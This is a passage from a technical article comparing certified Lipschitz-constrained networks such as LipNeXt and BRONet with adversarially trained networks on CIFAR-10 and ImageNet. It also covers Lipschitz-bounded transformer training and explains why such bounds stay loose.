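| LipNeXt | ImageNet | Certified | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | None |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 300 million generated |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.7 | 80.5 | Yes |

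The 81.7% for LipNeXt and the 73.7% for the adversarially trained network allow the attacker changes of different sizes, so the higher figure does not show that LipNeXt is more robust. LipNeXt's certificate covers changes to a CIFAR-10 image of ℓ2 length up to 36/255. The ℓ∞ budget used for the adversarially trained network allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, about twelve times as large.

A fairer comparison uses the same norm, the same test and no extra images. At an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, or about 0.42, the medium-sized BRONet had 62.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network without extra images in the 2020 list had 74.5% at the larger budget of 0.5, and even the ResNet-18 of Rice and colleagues had 67.7%. The best network's clean accuracy was also higher, at 90.9% compared with BRONet's 81.1%. Adversarial training therefore gave higher accuracy both with and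 without attacks, but it did not prove robustness for any image. The newer LipNeXt may have narrowed the gap, since its certified accuracy is higher than BRONet's.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy is much lower. By mid-2024, the best adversarially trained networks had reached about 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) mentions strong ImageNet results from large networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. LipNeXt's two certified ImageNet figures come from separately trained networks, and the clean accuracy of the one trained for the larger budget was 16 points lower than the other's.

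Larger networks do help. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels while keeping its depth at 32 layers. Certified accuracy at a budget of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. The networks in the table have up to two billion weights, while most earlier certified networks had at most a few tens of millions.

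### Why ℓ2 networks struggle against ℓ∞ attacks

In 2020, as part of their case against norm limits, Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on the best published CIFAR-10 network built with BCOP, an earlier method for orthogonal convolutions. The network's robust accuracy was 8.4%, against 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time, and its clean accuracy was only 72.2%. They also pointed out that such networks use unusual activations and layers, so any robustness they have may not come from the norm limit.

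The test's ℓ∞ attacks put the BCOP network at a disadvantage, because the network is designed to limit ℓ2 sensitivity. Consider a score $w^\top x$ whose weights have ℓ2 length 1. If all the weight is on one colour value, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 0.031. If the weight is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the same attacker can shift it by 1.74. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks favours the first score, which is 55 times less sensitive to this attacker, but an ℓ2 limit does not, because both scores are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2.

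The certificate weakens by the same factor, so a certified ℓ2 distance of 108/255 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95/255. To certify safety against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of 2.46. In one experiment where Lai and colleagues compared losses, no training image reached a margin above 2.0, even when the loss favored large margins more strongly.

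Newer orthogonal networks do better in the same test but are still far behind adversarially trained ones. The large BRONet, trained without extra images, had 81.6% clean accuracy and 21.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. An adversarially trained network from Rice and colleagues, also trained without extra images, has 53.4% robust accuracy on RobustBench. At 2/255, a budget close to what its ℓ2 certificates cover, the large BRONet had 68.8% accuracy.

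Other methods certify a network directly against ℓ∞ attacks by computing the range of values each unit can take. In the results that Lai and colleagues collected for perturbations of 8/255, the best of these networks had 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.7% accuracy under attack. Its certificates were therefore nearly exact, but its clean accuracy was only 52.0%.

### Do the two methods combine?

A common way to train a 1-Lipschitz network already resembles adversarial training. By the same argument as in the certificate, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise each wrong logit relative to the correct one by at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so the cross-entropy loss satisfies

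$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{\,f_j(x)-f_y(x)+\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}\Big).$$

PGD training searches for the maximum on the left and may underestimate it. Lipschitz-margin training minimizes the right-hand side, which is never below that maximum. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with a refined version of this loss that adjusts the added amount during training. These methods need no attack steps, so they avoid most of the computation that PGD training requires.

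Replacing the upper bound with PGD could still help. For the medium-sized BRONet, AutoAttack needed changes about twice the certified radius, so the upper bound probably penalizes many changes that no attacker can make. PGD would concentrate on the changes that do damage. It could raise accuracy under attack but lower certified accuracy, since its loss doesn't reward enlarging margins that already withstand the attack. With ℓ∞ attacks, PGD could also favour weights concentrated on fewer inputs, unlike the ℓ2 limit. These predictions come from the two losses, and BRONet's results don't test them because Lai and colleagues trained it without any attacked images.

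They tested whether the layers have to be strictly orthogonal by comparing seven kinds of convolution on CIFAR-10, keeping the basic design, loss and generated images the same. One was an ordinary convolution, with its norm estimated by power iteration and included in the loss during training.

| Convolution | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
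| Block reflector | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| Norm in the loss only | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| Cayley transform | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| Newton's method | 85.7 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 |

The Cayley transform turns a matrix $A$ with $A^\top=-A$ into the orthogonal matrix $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$. Relaxing the limit on the layers did not improve results here, but it scored at most half a point below the block reflector. The network that used Newton's method had to be much shallower to fit in memory, which may explain its lower accuracy. A loss that includes the network's overall Lipschitz constant seems to matter more than the exact norm of each layer.

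A strict limit does not prevent overfitting either. Without extra images, a LipNeXt with four times as many weights had 3.5 points more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, doubling the larger network's size raised both clean and certified accuracy. This matters for Farnia and colleagues' generalization argument because even networks with orthogonal layers can overfit in a way that more data would reduce.

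### Transformers

Limiting a transformer is harder, because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with a finite bound throughout training. They made four main changes to the usual design:

- Each residual block takes a weighted average of its input and its branch, with a weight of $1/N$ on the branch in a network of $N$ layers.
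- Attention divides the dot products by the dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, which makes it 1-Lipschitz when its inputs have norm at most one.
- The network has no layer normalization, which ordinary transformers use to keep the size of their signals stable.
- After every update, training limits the norms of the weight matrices and of the vectors that represent the words.

They measure a vector's size by the root mean square of its entries instead of its ℓ2 length, and use the largest value over all positions in the text. The cap on each matrix applies to a rescaled spectral norm.

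In about 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and transformers, Muon, a recent optimizer, reached a lower loss than the more common AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and Muon's updates have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. With weight decay of strength λ, a matrix of norm $w$ can then grow to at most $w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta$ in one step. This equals $w$ when $w=1/\lambda$, so weight decay strictly caps the norm at $1/\lambda$. AdamW has no such limit on its updates.

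Newhouse and colleagues also designed a soft cap that mostly affects large singular values. It replaces each singular value σ with $\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$, then adds α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while a value of 0.2 changes by less than 0.0001. The method applies these polynomials to the whole matrix, so it doesn't compute the singular values.

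A transformer with two million weights and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token with 60% accuracy on a small collection of Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, but that baseline may not have been well tuned.

The constraint reduced performance much more in a model with 145 million weights trained on internet text. The table shows the cap on the matrices, the resulting bound, the percent accuracy on new text and the largest single activation in a test batch.

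| Transformer | Cap | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | None | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, an earlier Lipschitz design | None | $10^{130}$ | 30.1 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2 | 103 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization, longer training | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5 | 160 |

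With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model was little more than half as accurate as the baseline. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

These enormous numbers come from multiplying worst cases over many layers. If both matrices in a feed-forward block have norm 16, the branch can stretch a change by up to 256. Taking a weighted average of the branch and the input in a 12-layer network reduces this to about 22 per block, which still multiplies to about $10^{16}$ over 12 blocks. Attention adds much more, because its bound grows with the size of the activations, and the calculation must assume they are as large as the weights allow. The measured activations were small, so the true constant is probably far below the bound, but nobody can certify robustness from that observation.

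The caps did make training more stable. The same design diverged without caps or layer normalization, while the capped versions trained normally. This benefit doesn't depend on a tight bound.

Newhouse and colleagues tested adversarial robustness on small fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers, not on their transformers. They compared two networks with about 45% clean accuracy, neither of which had adversarial training. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other had a bound of 7,619. These bounds use the root mean square norm, and for 3,072 inputs and ten outputs they correspond to ℓ2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435. As the ℓ2 attack budget grew, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly. The networks also used different optimizers, so the lower bound may not be the only reason for the difference.

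For language models, even a bound of 10 would give a weak guarantee, because an attacker who edits text replaces whole tokens instead of making tiny changes to numbers. The cap allows two token vectors to differ by up to 2 in root mean square, so replacing one token could change the logits by up to 20. LipNeXt avoids part of this problem because it classifies images, whose pixel values an attacker can change slightly, and uses shifts instead of attention. This let Hu and colleagues keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 in a network with more than ten times as many weights as the largest transformer Newhouse and colleagues trained.
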